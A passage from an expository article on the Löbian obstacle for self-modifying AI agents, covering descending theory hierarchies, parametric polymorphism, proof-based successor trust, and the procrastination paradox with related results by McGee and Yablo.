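An agent could have some of these properties without the others. A special rule that let an agent rely on its own later conclusions, but not on those of an identical machine, might give it reflective trust without naturalistic trust. If the agent copied itself to new hardware, the rule would leave unclear whether the copy's conclusions counted as its own. T+1 has coherent quantified beliefs about what T proves, as Goodstein's theorem shows, but not about what T+1 proves.

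### Whether a safety proof for each change is enough

People who work on software verification already prove that programs are safe, and their methods suggest a simple policy of letting the agent make any change to itself that comes with a proof of safety. Some safe changes will have no such proof, but the agent chooses its own designs and can favour those that are easy to verify. For example, it might divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of regions and list every move between regions that the new program could make. The list may include moves that never happen, but if no listed move leads into a forbidden region, the program is safe, and a computer can check this.

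Löb's theorem does not block proofs of this kind, because they are about what a program does and do not assume that any theory is sound. For example, an agent that replaces one sorting routine with a faster one can prove that both always give the same output. The objection is right about such cases, which include many of the changes a self-modifying program might make.

But A1 already follows the proposed policy, since it builds A0 only with a proof that this is safe. The obstacle is finding such a proof when A0 is itself a reasoner and will act on proofs that do not exist yet. To check a list of moves, A1 must understand the design in detail. A1 may understand A0 that well, but not A0's millionth descendant, which a far more intelligent agent will have designed on principles unknown to A1. A1 can only argue for that descendant's safety in general terms, by claiming that each generation builds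 safe successors because it demands proofs of safety. This argument is valid only if the proofs are sound.

We rely on the same assumption when we expect an agent that demands safety proofs to be safe. We believe that if T proves a change is safe, it is safe. We can believe this because we don't have to prove it in T. The agent has to reach the same conclusion about its successor using only T.

A harder version of the objection is that there is little reason to expect real systems to meet the problem. Human beings predict their own future reasoning well enough to make plans without proving that it is sound. Defenders of the research reply that ordinary human confidence is too low for a system that rewrites itself many times. If each rewrite has an independent one in 10,000 chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in 10,000 rewrites is about 63 per cent. This is a good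 reason to want very reliable self-modification, but it gives weaker support to the claim that the reliability must come from formal proof. The derivation of the obstacle applies only to agents that rely on formal proof for that reliability.

### Whether the definition of trust is at fault

In *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, Morgan Rogers argues that something is wrong with the 2013 draft's definition of trust. In the draft, to trust an agent is to prove formally that its conclusions will be true. By this definition A1 cannot trust itself either, although it acts on its own conclusions all the time.

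The argument starts from the fact that the symbols of a formal theory have no meaning of their own. Someone has to supply a semantic map, which assigns the symbols to things in the agent's environment, and the truth of the theory's conclusions depends on that map. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling can reason correctly from its axioms and still reach false conclusions about a game. Even without Löb's theorem, no theory could guarantee that its map is right. Rogers compares this to Hume's problem of induction, which is that logic alone cannot justify our expectations about the world.

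Every agent that acts on its reasoning must therefore assume that the reasoning is sound. Rogers calls this assumption a metalogical belief, meaning a belief about the agent's theory T that is not an axiom of T. Rogers argues that allowing such beliefs removes the obstacle. An agent that expects the conclusions it proves in T to be true will expect the same of conclusions anyone else proves in T, so it can delegate the search for proofs to a subordinate with more computing power. The agent need not be certain of this belief. It can test the belief against experience, and revise its theory or its semantic map when a conclusion turns out false.

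Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, replied in the comments that this brings back the hierarchy. If the metalogical belief affects what the agent does, then the agent reasons in a stronger system, T plus the belief that T is sound. It can trust agents that use only T, but not agents that share its metalogical belief, so it still cannot trust itself. Demski also distinguished adding "T is sound" to T, which is harmless if T is sound, from adding "T together with this very belief is sound", which nearly always makes the system inconsistent.

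Rogers answered that A1 does not need B, its subordinate, to believe anything about soundness. As long as B hands over valid proofs in T, B's other beliefs do not matter and could even be inconsistent. Rogers also said that A1 does not have to change how it reasons. Demski found this last claim the hardest to accept, because if A1 reasons exactly as before, it is the agent in the 2013 draft, and the theorem about that agent still holds. He argued that an agent might carry a semantic map "in its back pocket", but the map can help only if it affects the agent's decisions. He asked several times for a description of an agent that used the map.

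The natural way to turn Rogers's belief into a rule of action is to let A1 act once it knows that T proves an action safe, even if it has not seen the proof. This is the lower standard of proof discussed above. It lets A1 rely on an assistant that searches for proofs in T, which is a real gain and seems to be what Rogers mainly has in mind. But A1 still cannot approve a successor that acts by the same rule, because A1 would know only that T proves that T proves the successor's actions safe, and the rule requires A1 to know that T proves them safe.

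Demski and Rogers also disagreed about what a definition of trust should cover. Demski wanted a definition on which A trusts B if A willingly relies on B to carry out critical tasks. If simple logical agents cannot trust themselves in this sense, he considered that a flaw in the agents. Rogers held that the draft's problem concerns only B's reasoning, since the draft stipulates that B acts on what it proves. He considered it a separate and much more general problem to make sure that a real subordinate acts on its reasoning in ways we approve of.

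Demski granted that one could respond to the obstacle by building the agent's basic decision procedure from something other than logic. A learned system might decide when to rely on formal proofs, much as people do. He thought anyone who wants to describe decisions in logical terms would still have to explain why a logical agent should need something outside logic to justify trusting it. Much later, he wrote that he had been wrong to insist on a definition of trust that forces the obstacle, and noted that the 2013 draft claims only that Löb's theorem seems, on a naive approach, to be an obstacle.

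## Constructions that tile although Löb's theorem holds

The hierarchy T, T+1, T+2 and so on doesn't support tiling because every descent through it ends. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft contains two ways around this. Marcello Herreshoff numbers the theories downwards without end, so there is always a lower one. Benja Fallenstein keeps a single theory and lets each agent rely on its successor's proofs for one step fewer than those proofs cover. Löb's theorem still holds for every theory in both constructions, and no agent assumes that its own theory is sound.

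### A hierarchy without a bottom

Take PA as the base theory. We would like T−0 to be PA plus axioms expressing that T−1 is sound, T−1 to be PA plus axioms expressing that T−2 is sound, and so on. In T+n, the number counts the levels that are left. Here it only counts how many generations have passed. For each property A, T−n would contain the axiom:

for every x, if T−(n+1) proves A(x), then A(x)

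This definition has no starting point, because T−0 depends on T−1, which depends on T−2, and so on. The diagonal lemma still lets us write down all the theories at once, with each one referring to the code of the next. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* shows that the definition also has only one solution, in the sense that if PA can verify that two sequences of theories both satisfy it, they have the same theorems.

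The proof uses Löb's theorem. Suppose PA proves that the two sequences agree. Every theory in either sequence contains PA, so it proves this too. Each theory therefore proves that "provable in the next theory of the first sequence" is equivalent to "provable in the next theory of the second". This makes the axioms of the two sequences interchangeable, so the sequences agree. PA can formalize this argument, so it proves "if PA proves that the sequences agree, then they agree". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that they agree.

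The only solution is useless because its theories are inconsistent. Suppose every theory in the sequence proves every sentence. Then "T−(n+1) proves A(x)" is always true, and PA can verify this, so the axiom of T−n yields A(x) for every property A. A sequence of inconsistent theories therefore satisfies the definition, and since there is only one solution, T−0 is inconsistent.

### Herreshoff's condition

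Herreshoff adds a condition to the axioms. Let ψ(n) be the statement "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics that is much stronger than PA. For each property A, T−n now contains the axiom:

if ψ(n), then for every x, if T−(n+1) proves A(x), then A(x)

The condition hardly weakens an individual agent. T−0 proves ψ(0) by checking that 0 does not code such a proof, so it proves unconditionally that T−1 is sound. T−1 does the same with ψ(1). An agent that reasons in T−0 can therefore approve a successor that reasons in T−1, by the same argument that let an agent with T+1 approve one with T. That successor can approve one that reasons in T−2. The agent in the millionth generation still has all of PA and can still prove the next theory sound.

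The condition matters only when reasoning about all the theories at once. The naive version collapsed because PA could verify, for all n at once, that inconsistent theories satisfy the definition. With the condition, PA would first have to prove that ψ(n) is provable for every n. PA can prove ψ(0), ψ(1) and so on separately, but not this general claim.

The construction depends on ψ mentioning ZF rather than PA. If ψ(n) were "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in PA", PA could prove that every ψ(n) is provable, by the two-case argument in Weaver's puzzle. The condition would make no difference, and the sequence would collapse like the naive one. The two-case argument fails for ZF because a contradiction in ZF would not make PA inconsistent.

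### The first bad line

The proof that T−0 is consistent starts by assuming that ZF is inconsistent. There would then be a smallest number for which ψ is false, say 3.

| Theory | Its condition | What the theory amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| T−3 | ψ(3) is false, and PA proves this by calculation | PA, because the extra axioms have no effect |
| T−2 | ψ(2) is true | PA plus the soundness of PA, which is PA+1 |
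| T−1 | ψ(1) is true | PA+2 |
| T−0 | ψ(0) is true | PA+3 |

The endless sequence would turn out to be the ordinary hierarchy, with T−3 at the bottom. The same happens wherever the first bad line falls, so T−0 would be PA+n for some finite n. ZF can define truth for arithmetic and proves that every PA+n is sound. So ZF proves that if ZF is inconsistent, then T−0 is consistent.

Suppose T−0 were inconsistent. ZF could then prove this, because the derivation of a contradiction can be checked in ZF. By the result just proved, ZF would also prove its own consistency, so ZF would be inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Therefore, if ZF is consistent, T−0 is too. The later theories are then also consistent, because T−0 proves everything they prove.

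### What T−0 gets wrong

The theories are consistent, but they are not sound. Let X be the sentence "for every n, ψ(n)", which expresses that ZF is consistent. Every theory in the sequence proves ¬X. To see why, let P be the claim that they all do, and suppose that PA proves P. Then for any n:

1. T−n contains PA, so T−n proves P.
2. In particular, T−n proves that T−(n+1) proves ¬X.
3. By its extra axioms, T−n therefore proves ψ(n) → ¬X.
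4. X implies ψ(n), so T−n proves X → ¬X, which is equivalent to ¬X.

Since n could be any number, P is true. PA can carry out these steps, so it proves "if PA proves P, then P". By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.

T−0 therefore proves each of ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on, but also proves that ψ fails for some number. If ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the last theorem is false and T−0 has no standard model. An agent using T−0 could wait for ever for a search to end, as could one using PA with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. Replacing ψ with another condition would not help, because the derivation uses only the fact that "every number satisfies ψ" implies each case.

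The trade-off is general. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) starts from the result that no infinite sequence of sufficiently strong, 2-consistent theories that a computer could list has each theory proving the next one 2-consistent. 2-consistency is stronger than consistency and weaker than soundness. It follows that in any infinite, listable sequence of such theories, some theory either has false theorems or does not prove the full soundness of the next.

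Łełyk and Walsh study whether sequences too complicated for a computer to list would escape this limit, and find that the answer depends partly on how one specifies the sequence. For theories that also deal with sets of numbers, *An incompleteness theorem via ordinal analysis* (2021) shows that no sequence, computable or not, has each theory proving that the next is right about sentences of the form "for every set of numbers, …", if the theories are in fact right about such sentences.

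*Waterfall Truth Predicates* applies the same idea to truth. Tarski's theorem prevents a language from defining truth for its own sentences, and the usual response is a hierarchy in which each language defines truth for the languages below it. The post reverses this hierarchy, so that each truth predicate covers sentences containing the predicates later in an infinite list. But a theory with such a predicate can use it to prove the next theory sound, which recreates the inconsistent naive sequence.

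### Sound theories with less trust

Settling for less trust turns out to be useful. At MIRI's December 2013 workshop, Paul Christiano and Fallenstein found an endless sequence of sound theories, described by Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*. We can call the theories S0, S1, S2 and so on. Each one is PA with a single extra axiom:

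Sn: if ψ(n), then S(n+1) is consistent

Here ψ refers to ZFC. The first-bad-line argument shows that all these theories are consistent if ZFC is. In that case they are also sound, because the only axiom Sn adds to PA is that S(n+1) is consistent if ψ(n) holds, and this axiom is true since S(n+1) is consistent.

Knowing that a successor's theory is consistent is enough for some goals, because a consistent theory that contains PA never wrongly proves that a search will go on for ever, and PA can verify this. Suppose the world is computable and an agent with S0 builds a successor with S1. If S1 proves "the door is shut at every time t", the agent can conclude that the door is shut at every time, because S0 proves that S1 is consistent.

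This works for any Π1 statement, which is a statement of the form "for every number, …" where a calculation can check each case. "The world is never destroyed" is a Π1 statement if a calculation can establish whether the world still exists at time t. "The door will be shut at some time" is not Π1, and neither is ¬X, the false theorem of T−0, because it claims that a certain number exists. The derivation of ¬X therefore fails for these theories.

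The successors get weaker, since S0 proves that S1 is consistent and S1 cannot. Fallenstein argues that the loss is small by the standard measure of a theory's strength, its proof-theoretic ordinal, which is roughly the length of induction the theory can justify. The ordinals never rise along the sequence, and no sequence of ordinals can keep falling forever, so from some generation onwards all the theories have the same ordinal. An agent that starts there can have endless descendants whose theories are equally strong in this sense, though each theory still proves a little less than the one before it.

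### A theory with a step counter

Fallenstein's contribution to the 2013 draft, parametric polymorphism, removes even this small loss. It adds a constant κ to the language of arithmetic. κ stands for some natural number, but the axioms do not settle which one. The theory Tκ is PA plus the following axiom for every sentence φ, with a version that also covers formulas with variables:

if κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ

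Suppose Tκ proves "the door stays shut for κ steps". The axiom then gives "if κ > 0, the door stays shut for κ − 1 steps". An agent may rely on its own theory's conclusions, but each time it does so, the guarantee covers one fewer step.

We can prove by induction on κ that Tκ is sound whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 is false, so the extra axioms are true. Suppose they are true when κ is k. The rules of inference preserve truth, so every theorem φ of Tκ is also true when κ is k. When κ is k + 1, replacing κ by κ − 1 in φ gives a sentence about k, which we have just shown is true. So the extra axioms are also true when κ is k + 1.

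This proof uses a notion of truth that Tκ cannot define, so we can carry it out but an agent that reasons in Tκ cannot. Löb's theorem also limits what the agent can prove about κ. If φ does not mention κ, lowering κ leaves φ unchanged, and the axiom becomes "if κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ, then φ". If Tκ proved κ > 0, it would therefore prove its own soundness for all such sentences and, by Löb's theorem, be inconsistent. So the agent can never prove that it has even one step of trust left, and its reasoning must also be correct when κ is 0.

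### Three generations with κ = 3

Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a door shut, and the agent acts once per step. The agent at step t takes an action only after proving in Tκ that, if it takes the action, the door will be shut for κ steps starting at step t. If it finds no such proof, it bolts the door permanently and switches itself off. We assume that every agent can prove directly that a bolted door stays shut.

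At step 1, agent A1 considers building A2, which has the same theory and the same rule. A1 can calculate that the door stays shut during step 1 while it builds A2. If κ is 0, A1 has nothing more to prove. If κ is greater than 0, A1 doesn't know which action A2 will choose, but it can reason that A2 will either bolt the door or take an action for which Tκ proves that the door will be shut for κ steps from step 2. By the axiom, the door will then be shut for κ − 1 steps from step 2. Together with step 1, this makes κ steps from step 1, which satisfies A1's rule, so A1 builds A2.

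A2 can use the same argument to build A3, and A3 can use it to build A4. None of them has to know the value of κ. If we read κ as 3 in A1's theorem, we can follow how its truth depends on the later proofs:

| Agent | What it proves about its action | Value of κ at which A1 relies on this | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | shut for κ steps from step 1 | 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| A2 | shut for κ steps from step 2 | 2 | 2 and 3 |
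| A3 | shut for κ steps from step 3 | 1 | 3 |
| A4 | shut for κ steps from step 4 | 0 | none |

The numbers decrease as they did in the hierarchy T+n, but only in our explanation. A3's theory is no weaker than A1's. A3's theorem is also true when κ is 3, and it then covers steps 3, 4 and 5. Since Tκ is sound for every value of κ, we can conclude from outside that the door stays shut for as long as we like. The agents cannot conclude this, because each proves only that the door is shut for κ steps. We wanted it to stay shut for ever.

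### Scoring the two constructions

The 2013 draft's four desiderata for trust show what each construction gains.

| Desideratum | Theories T−n | Theory Tκ |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinitely tiling trust | The line never ends, though each theory proves a little less than the one before | Yes, with the same theory in every generation |
| Reflectively coherent quantified belief | About what the next theory proves, but not about its own proofs | Only if κ > 0, and with κ lowered by one |
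| Reflective trust | No: T−0 trusts T−1 but not T−0 | Only if κ > 0, and with κ lowered by one |
| Naturalistic trust | Only towards reasoners further down the line | Towards any reasoner that uses Tκ, at the cost of a step |

Both constructions look most artificial in cases of naturalistic trust. Suppose an agent with T−3 meets a machine with T−5 that another team built. The agent can rely on the machine's proofs, but the machine can't rely on the agent's, although neither reasons better than the other in any ordinary sense. Two agents with Tκ treat each other equally, but if one proves that the door is safe for the next κ steps, the other may conclude only that it is safe for the next κ − 1. A parent that relies on its successor makes up the missing step by checking the present step itself. Two agents reasoning about the same moment can't make it up this way, so they lose a step each time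 they pass a conclusion back and forth.

The constructions prove that agents can go on trusting their successors forever without any successor using a theory weaker than a fixed base theory. Löb's theorem therefore does not force every line of proof-based agents to weaken until no strength is left. But neither agent can endorse its own theory outright. T−0 provides no guarantee about itself, and Tκ proves its own consistency only on the condition that κ > 0, which it cannot prove. An agent can still build a successor without that endorsement if we design the theories so that something slightly weaker is enough.

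### Unknown surroundings and expected utility

The agents described so far know the rules of their world completely. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a draft by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, also covers deterministic worlds that the agent knows only in part. In these worlds, a successor will act on observations its parent has not made. The successor can prove a conditional, "if the sensors show this, then this action is safe". The parent can then reason about every possible observation at once, and does not have to trust new axioms that the successor adds later.

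The draft also takes what it describes as a crude first step towards probabilities and expected utility. An agent that maximises expected utility must show that no alternative is better than the action it takes. Under the Vingean principle, a parent cannot work out exactly how well its successor will do, and can at most prove a lower bound. This bound can show that building the successor beats a fixed alternative, but not that it is the best choice available.

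The follow-up paper, *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014), builds on the fixed alternative. Its agent has a fallback policy, such as doing nothing, along with a suggester and a verifier. The suggester, which can be arbitrarily clever and untrustworthy, proposes an action together with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least that of the fallback. The verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes the action if the proof is valid and follows the fallback policy otherwise. The safety of the design therefore depends on the proof theory and the fallback, while the suggester only affects how much good the agent does.

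Suppose the agent considers rewriting itself into a successor of the same kind. Fallenstein and Soares ask it to prove two things:

- The rewrite would be good enough even if the successor only ever used its own fallback. Say there is a 1 per cent chance that something interferes and the successor never runs, which has utility 0, and the successor's fallback has expected utility 0.7 if it does run. The rewrite is then worth at least 0.99 × 0.7 = 0.693. If the parent's own fallback is worth 0.6, the rewrite passes.
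- Whatever the successor observes, the action it takes is at least as good as its fallback.

The second claim runs into the Löbian obstacle because the parent has to trust the successor's proofs about its actions. Allowing for uncertainty about the world has not removed it.

Fallenstein and Soares get past it for some agents that use the sound theories S0, S1, S2 and so on. These theories support trust only in Π1 statements. A comparison of two expected utilities can be such a statement even when utility accumulates over an endless future, if the agent gives later steps less weight so that the total weight is finite. "This action is at least as good as the fallback" then means that, for every pair of times s and t, the action's expected utility up to time s, plus the most it could still add after s, is at least the fallback's expected utility up to time t. If a computer can calculate the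 utilities and weights, each pair can be checked in finitely many steps, so the comparison is a Π1 statement.

Suppose the steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and utility at each step is between 0 and 1. If an action earns nothing in the first two steps, it can earn at most 1/4 in total. If the fallback earns 1/2 in the first step, two steps of calculation show that the action is worse. An agent that reasons in Sn can therefore trust a later version that proves such comparisons in S(n+1), and the sequence of rewrites need not end. The paper sketches this result without a full proof.

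### Gödel machines and causal graphs

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is similar to this agent. It is a design for a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved the rewrite useful. The main difference is that its fallback is to continue unchanged. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the obstacle therefore arises twice. The machine cannot approve a rewrite that keeps its theory, because it cannot prove that theory sound. It also cannot prove that any other action is strictly better than continuing unchanged, because it cannot prove its theory consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine could accept a proof of anything, and might by luck accept the best possible policy. A simple fallback that does not search for proofs avoids the second problem.

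*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) applies the 2014 argument to a more general description of the world. A causal graph represents a world as variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. The agent occupies one variable, reads some of the others and influences some of the rest. It builds a successor by causing another variable to behave according to a program it chooses.

In the first version of the proof, the parent must be certain that the other variable will run the program. Cosmic rays, hardware faults or rival agents could prevent this, so the second version only requires that the attempt be worth making given the chance of failure. Soares shows how to represent Botworld, a grid world in which robots can build and reprogram other robots, as a graph that meets the conditions. Both versions assume that the parent's theory proves the successor's theory sound. The result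 concerns what a parent must know about its surroundings, so it still needs something like the sequence S0, S1, S2 to supply the trust.

### The 2015 report and a theorem prover

*Vingean Reflection*, the report by Fallenstein and Soares that MIRI released in January 2015, accepts that no real system will act only on proofs but defends studying agents that do. It argues that the usual account of rational choice, in which an agent works out the expected utility of each option and picks the highest, does not respect the Vingean principle at all, because it assumes that the agent can evaluate options whose value depends on what a smarter successor will do. Proof-based agents at least reason about a successor in general terms. This is a good argument for using them as a model, though it leaves open how far results about them would carry over to agents that do not use proofs.

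In the same year, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented part of the theory in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic, a formal language expressive enough for most of mathematics and for verifying software. Their paper, *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, describes how they implemented a principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ". A user who has shown that a proof of φ exists can then obtain φ itself as a theorem in HOL4.

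By Löb's theorem, HOL4 cannot justify this principle from its ordinary axioms, so Fallenstein and Kumar add the assumption that a large cardinal exists, meaning an infinite set so big that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove it exists. HOL4 can then construct a model of higher-order logic inside itself and prove that every theorem of the logic is true in the model. Much of their work is showing that φ means the same thing inside the model as outside. Otherwise, a proof that φ holds in the model would not establish anything about the program that the user wants to verify.

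One large cardinal supports one level of trust, as in the step from T to T+1. To go further, the paper assumes an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals and adapts parametric polymorphism to it, a technique called model polymorphism. The theorems do not specify how many levels of the hierarchy they rely on, and trusting a successor's proof uses up one level, just as it lowers κ by one in Tκ. The technique is meant for verifying programs that can replace themselves, and it shows that the step counter can work in a practical proof checker. It requires an assumption much stronger than anything needed to verify ordinary software.

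## The procrastination paradox: self-trust that is consistent but mistaken

An agent can also trust its successors too much. Suppose its goal is that somebody presses a button, no matter when. At each step 1, 2, 3 and so on, the agent can press the button or leave it to its successor, which runs the same program and faces the same choice. Fallenstein and Soares showed in 2014 that an agent that trusts its successor's proofs enough never presses the button. They called this the procrastination paradox, after people who keep planning to do a job later. Yudkowsky had used a version of the argument in 2013 against one way around the Löbian obstacle, and Fallenstein used another in 2014 against a system that replaces proofs with probabilities.

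### Why nobody presses the button

Let B(n) be the sentence "some agent presses the button at step n or later". The agent at step n looks for a proof in T of B(n + 1). If it finds one, it doesn't press the button, because it has proved that a later agent will. Otherwise, it presses the button. We assume every agent has enough time to find short proofs.

At step 1, the agent can reason in T as follows:

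1. The agent at step 2 will press the button unless it finds a proof of B(3), because that is how its program works.
2. If it presses, B(2) is true.
3. If it finds a proof of B(3), then □B(3) is true.
4. □B(3) → B(3), so in that case B(3) is true.
5. B(3) implies B(2), because step 3 or later is also step 2 or later.
6. B(2) is therefore true in either case.

The agent has now proved B(2), so it doesn't press the button. The agent at step 2 can repeat the argument with every number raised by one to prove B(3), so it doesn't press the button either. The same happens at every later step, so nobody ever presses the button, although every agent has a proof that somebody will.

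Only line 4 uses trust. It is the instance of the soundness schema for B(3), and the later agents need the corresponding instances for B(4), B(5) and so on. The other lines use only the successor's program and ordinary logic.

Fallenstein and Soares get the same result from the two conditions under which their agent approves a rewrite. If pressing is the fallback, and the utility is 1 if somebody presses and 0 otherwise, then the successor's fallback is good enough, because pressing at step 2 is worth as much as pressing now. If the agent trusts the successor's proofs, it can also conclude that the successor will do at least as well as that fallback. So the argument for endless delay is the same one we wanted agents to use when approving harmless changes to themselves.

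### Inconsistent in one theory, consistent in a sequence

If all the agents reason in the same theory T, the trust in line 4 makes T inconsistent. This follows from Löb's theorem when the trust covers every sentence. Fallenstein and Soares point out that if T trusted its own proofs that an action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, it would prove this about every action, with the absurd consequence that the fallback would be the worst possible policy.

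T is also inconsistent if it trusts its own proofs only of the sentences B(n). The six-line argument works for every n, and T can prove that it does. T therefore proves that every agent finds its proof and leaves the button unpressed, but it also proves B(2), that some agent presses the button.

The endless sequence T−n, in which each theory proves the next one sound, avoids this contradiction. If the agent at step n reasons in T−n, line 4 requires T−1 to prove that B(3) is true if T−2 proves it. T−1 does prove this, and every later agent can rely on the next theory in the same way, so again no agent presses the button. A LessWrong post on open problems in Vingean reflection notes that the sequence fails this test as a direct result of each theory proving the next one sound. T−1 proves the false sentence B(2), yet it is consistent if ZF is.

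T−1 avoids a contradiction because its theorems place the button press at a non-standard step. T−1 also proves that the condition ψ fails for some number. If m is the first such number, T−m is just PA, and the agent at step m has no special reason to trust later agents. It presses the button unless PA proves that a later agent will, and T−1 proves that if PA proves this, it is true. So T−1 proves that somebody presses the button at step m or later. But m exists only in non-standard models, where it is larger than every ordinary number.

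A theory is ω-inconsistent if, for some property P, it proves that some number has P and also proves of each particular number that it does not have P. T−1 is ω-inconsistent because it proves that the agent presses the button at some step, and also proves for each particular step, by computing the output of the agent's program, that the agent does not press the button at that step.

In *Forever Undecided*, the logician Raymond Smullyan compares an ω-inconsistent theory to a cheque marked "Payable at some bank". If there are finitely many banks, we can show that the cheque is worthless by trying them all, but if there are infinitely many, each refusal is compatible with the promise that some other bank will pay. Adding the false axiom that PA is inconsistent to PA gives another ω-inconsistent theory.

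### McGee's theorem and Yablo's paradox

Philosophers had met this kind of failure in theories of truth. Vann McGee proved in 1985 that a theory of arithmetic with an added predicate "true" is ω-inconsistent if it has four properties that seem reasonable:

- If the theory proves x, it proves that x is true.
- It proves that if x → y and x are true, y is true.
- It proves that x and ¬x are never both true.
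- It proves that if A(n) is true for every number n, then "for every n, A(n)" is true.

The proof uses a list of sentences. W₀ is a sentence W, W₁ is "W₀ is true", W₂ is "W₁ is true", and so on. By the diagonal lemma, we can choose W to be equivalent to "some sentence in this list is not true".

Suppose W is false. Then every sentence in the list is true, including W. Since W₁, W₂ and the rest are true, the fourth property makes "every sentence in the list is true" true. That sentence is equivalent to ¬W, so W and ¬W are both true, which the third property rules out. The theory therefore proves W. By the first property, it also proves that W₀ is true, that W₁ is true, and so on for each sentence in the list, although W implies that one of them is not true.

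Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard described a consistent theory with these four properties in 1987. It proves that no contradiction is true, so it would be inconsistent if Löb's theorem applied to its truth predicate. The theory escapes Löb's theorem but is still ω-inconsistent. Its theorems about ordinary arithmetic are all true, and only its claims about truth go wrong.

Stephen Yablo's 1993 paradox is even more like the button problem. We get it by replacing proof with truth in the agents' rule, so that each agent presses exactly when no later agent does. Suppose the agent at step 5 presses. Then nobody presses from step 6 onwards. But the agent at step 6 must then press, because no later agent does, and this is a contradiction. The same argument applies to every step, so nobody presses. But then the rule requires the agent at step 1 to press, which is also a contradiction.

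No pattern of pressing and leaving satisfies this rule at every ordinary step, but any finite number of agents can follow it. For example, the first hundred agents follow it if they all leave the button, the agent at step 101 presses it, and no later agent does. A theory with a separate axiom for each agent is therefore consistent, because any derivation uses only finitely many of the axioms. The theory is also ω-inconsistent, because it proves that some agent presses the button and also proves, for each particular agent, that this agent does not.

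### Sound theories and falling counters

An agent that reasons in a sound theory cannot put the task off forever. If no agent ever pressed the button, the agent at step 1 would have proved B(2), which would be false. Fallenstein's sequence of sound theories therefore avoids this failure. The sequence supports trust only in Π1 statements, and B(3) is not one, so line 4 fails and the agent presses the button.

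If all the agents reason in ZFC, the Löbian obstacle has the same effect, and Fallenstein and Soares describe it as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox". But if the agents' fallback were not to press the button, the same lack of trust could leave them all waiting.

Parametric polymorphism, the construction with the step counter κ, also passes. B(3) does not mention κ, so from a proof of B(3) in Tκ the agent can conclude only "if κ > 0, then B(3)". It cannot prove κ > 0, so it cannot conclude B(2). The agent would still fall short if we lowered the standard and let each agent leave the button after proving "if κ > 0, somebody will press it later", because relying on the successor's proof would lower κ by one and give only "if κ > 1, somebody will press it later".

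But an agent with Tκ also rejects sensible delays. Even if its successor will have better instruments and can pick the best moment to press, the agent cannot leave the decision to the successor's proofs, because its reasoning must be correct when κ is 0, and then those proofs guarantee nothing. Changing the goal to "somebody presses within κ steps from now" does not help, since when κ is 0 this means pressing now. Parametric polymorphism suits goals that we can divide into steps, such as keeping a door shut, better than goals that an agent may achieve at any time.

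The finite hierarchy T+n allows some delay. If the agent at step 1 reasons in T+100 and each successor drops one level, the first hundred agents leave the button unpressed. The agent at step 101 reasons in T and trusts no successor, so it presses. Similarly, if there is a deadline at step 100, the number of remaining steps falls until the last agent can't leave the job to a successor. But adding a deadline changes the goal, and an agent that wants a cure for a disease, however long it takes, may have no good date to choose.

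A comment on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post about a probabilistic version of the problem, compares the agents' mistake to a recursive definition with no base case. Each agent leaves pressing the button to the next, and no agent ever has to do it. If every delay lowers a quantity that cannot keep falling forever, some agent eventually presses the button.

That quantity can be an infinite ordinal. Suppose each agent that waits must lower a counter, and an agent whose counter is at 0 must press:

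| Starting counter | How long the agents can wait |
|---|---|
| 5 | Five steps |
| ω | The first agent that waits picks a finite number, and the agents can then wait that many more steps |
| ω + 5 | Five steps before an agent has to pick the number |
| ω + ω | The first agent that waits picks how many more steps can pass before an agent has to pick the final number |

*Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* considers using ordinals in this way in place of κ. The substitution alone adds little, but a stronger version of the system can express goals such as "do this eventually, but you have a while before you must choose a deadline". Some goals remain difficult to express, for reasons closely related to the procrastination paradox. An ordinal counter always reaches 0, so it cannot represent permission to wait without limit.

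The same need for a starting case arises when an agent imitates a copy of itself. The LessWrong post imagines an agent that faces a hard calculation and sees a copy choose an action in the same situation. Since the copy takes only actions it has proved safe, the agent might save time by taking the same action. One commenter objected that somebody could then tell the agent that it was about to take a certain action, and it would conclude that the action was safe and take it. The author then added the condition that the copy must have made the decision on its own, or that the chain of copies must have a starting point. Even then, an agent with Tκ cannot imitate its copy, because it trusts copies about later decisions but not about the present one.

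### Making delay costly

We can also make the agent value a late press less. Suppose pressing at step n is worth 1/2ⁿ. Pressing now, at step 1, is worth 1/2, but the successor's fallback of pressing at step 2 is worth only 1/4, so leaving the button unpressed fails the first of Fallenstein and Soares's conditions.

The post on reflective oracles mentions Fallenstein's more general suggestion to allow only continuous utility functions, so that sufficiently late actions make little difference. The original button goal is not continuous, because even after a million steps without a press, everything still depends on what happens later. This restriction would exclude some goals that people care about. In the comments, the post's author asks whether a wonderful civilisation that lasts for a finite time and then dies could ever be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely. Anyone who thinks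 it couldn't has a goal that is not continuous.

Another participant found it hard to take the paradox seriously, since many methods of reasoning fail when time is infinite, and such situations seem very unlikely. Their best defence of it was that a person sees immediately that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it, so a formalism without this inference has not captured how people reason. No real line of agents goes on for ever, but the mistake already occurs at step 1, where the agent acts on a proof of a false sentence. If the line ended unexpectedly after a thousand steps, nobody would have pressed the button.

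### What a proof of consistency leaves open

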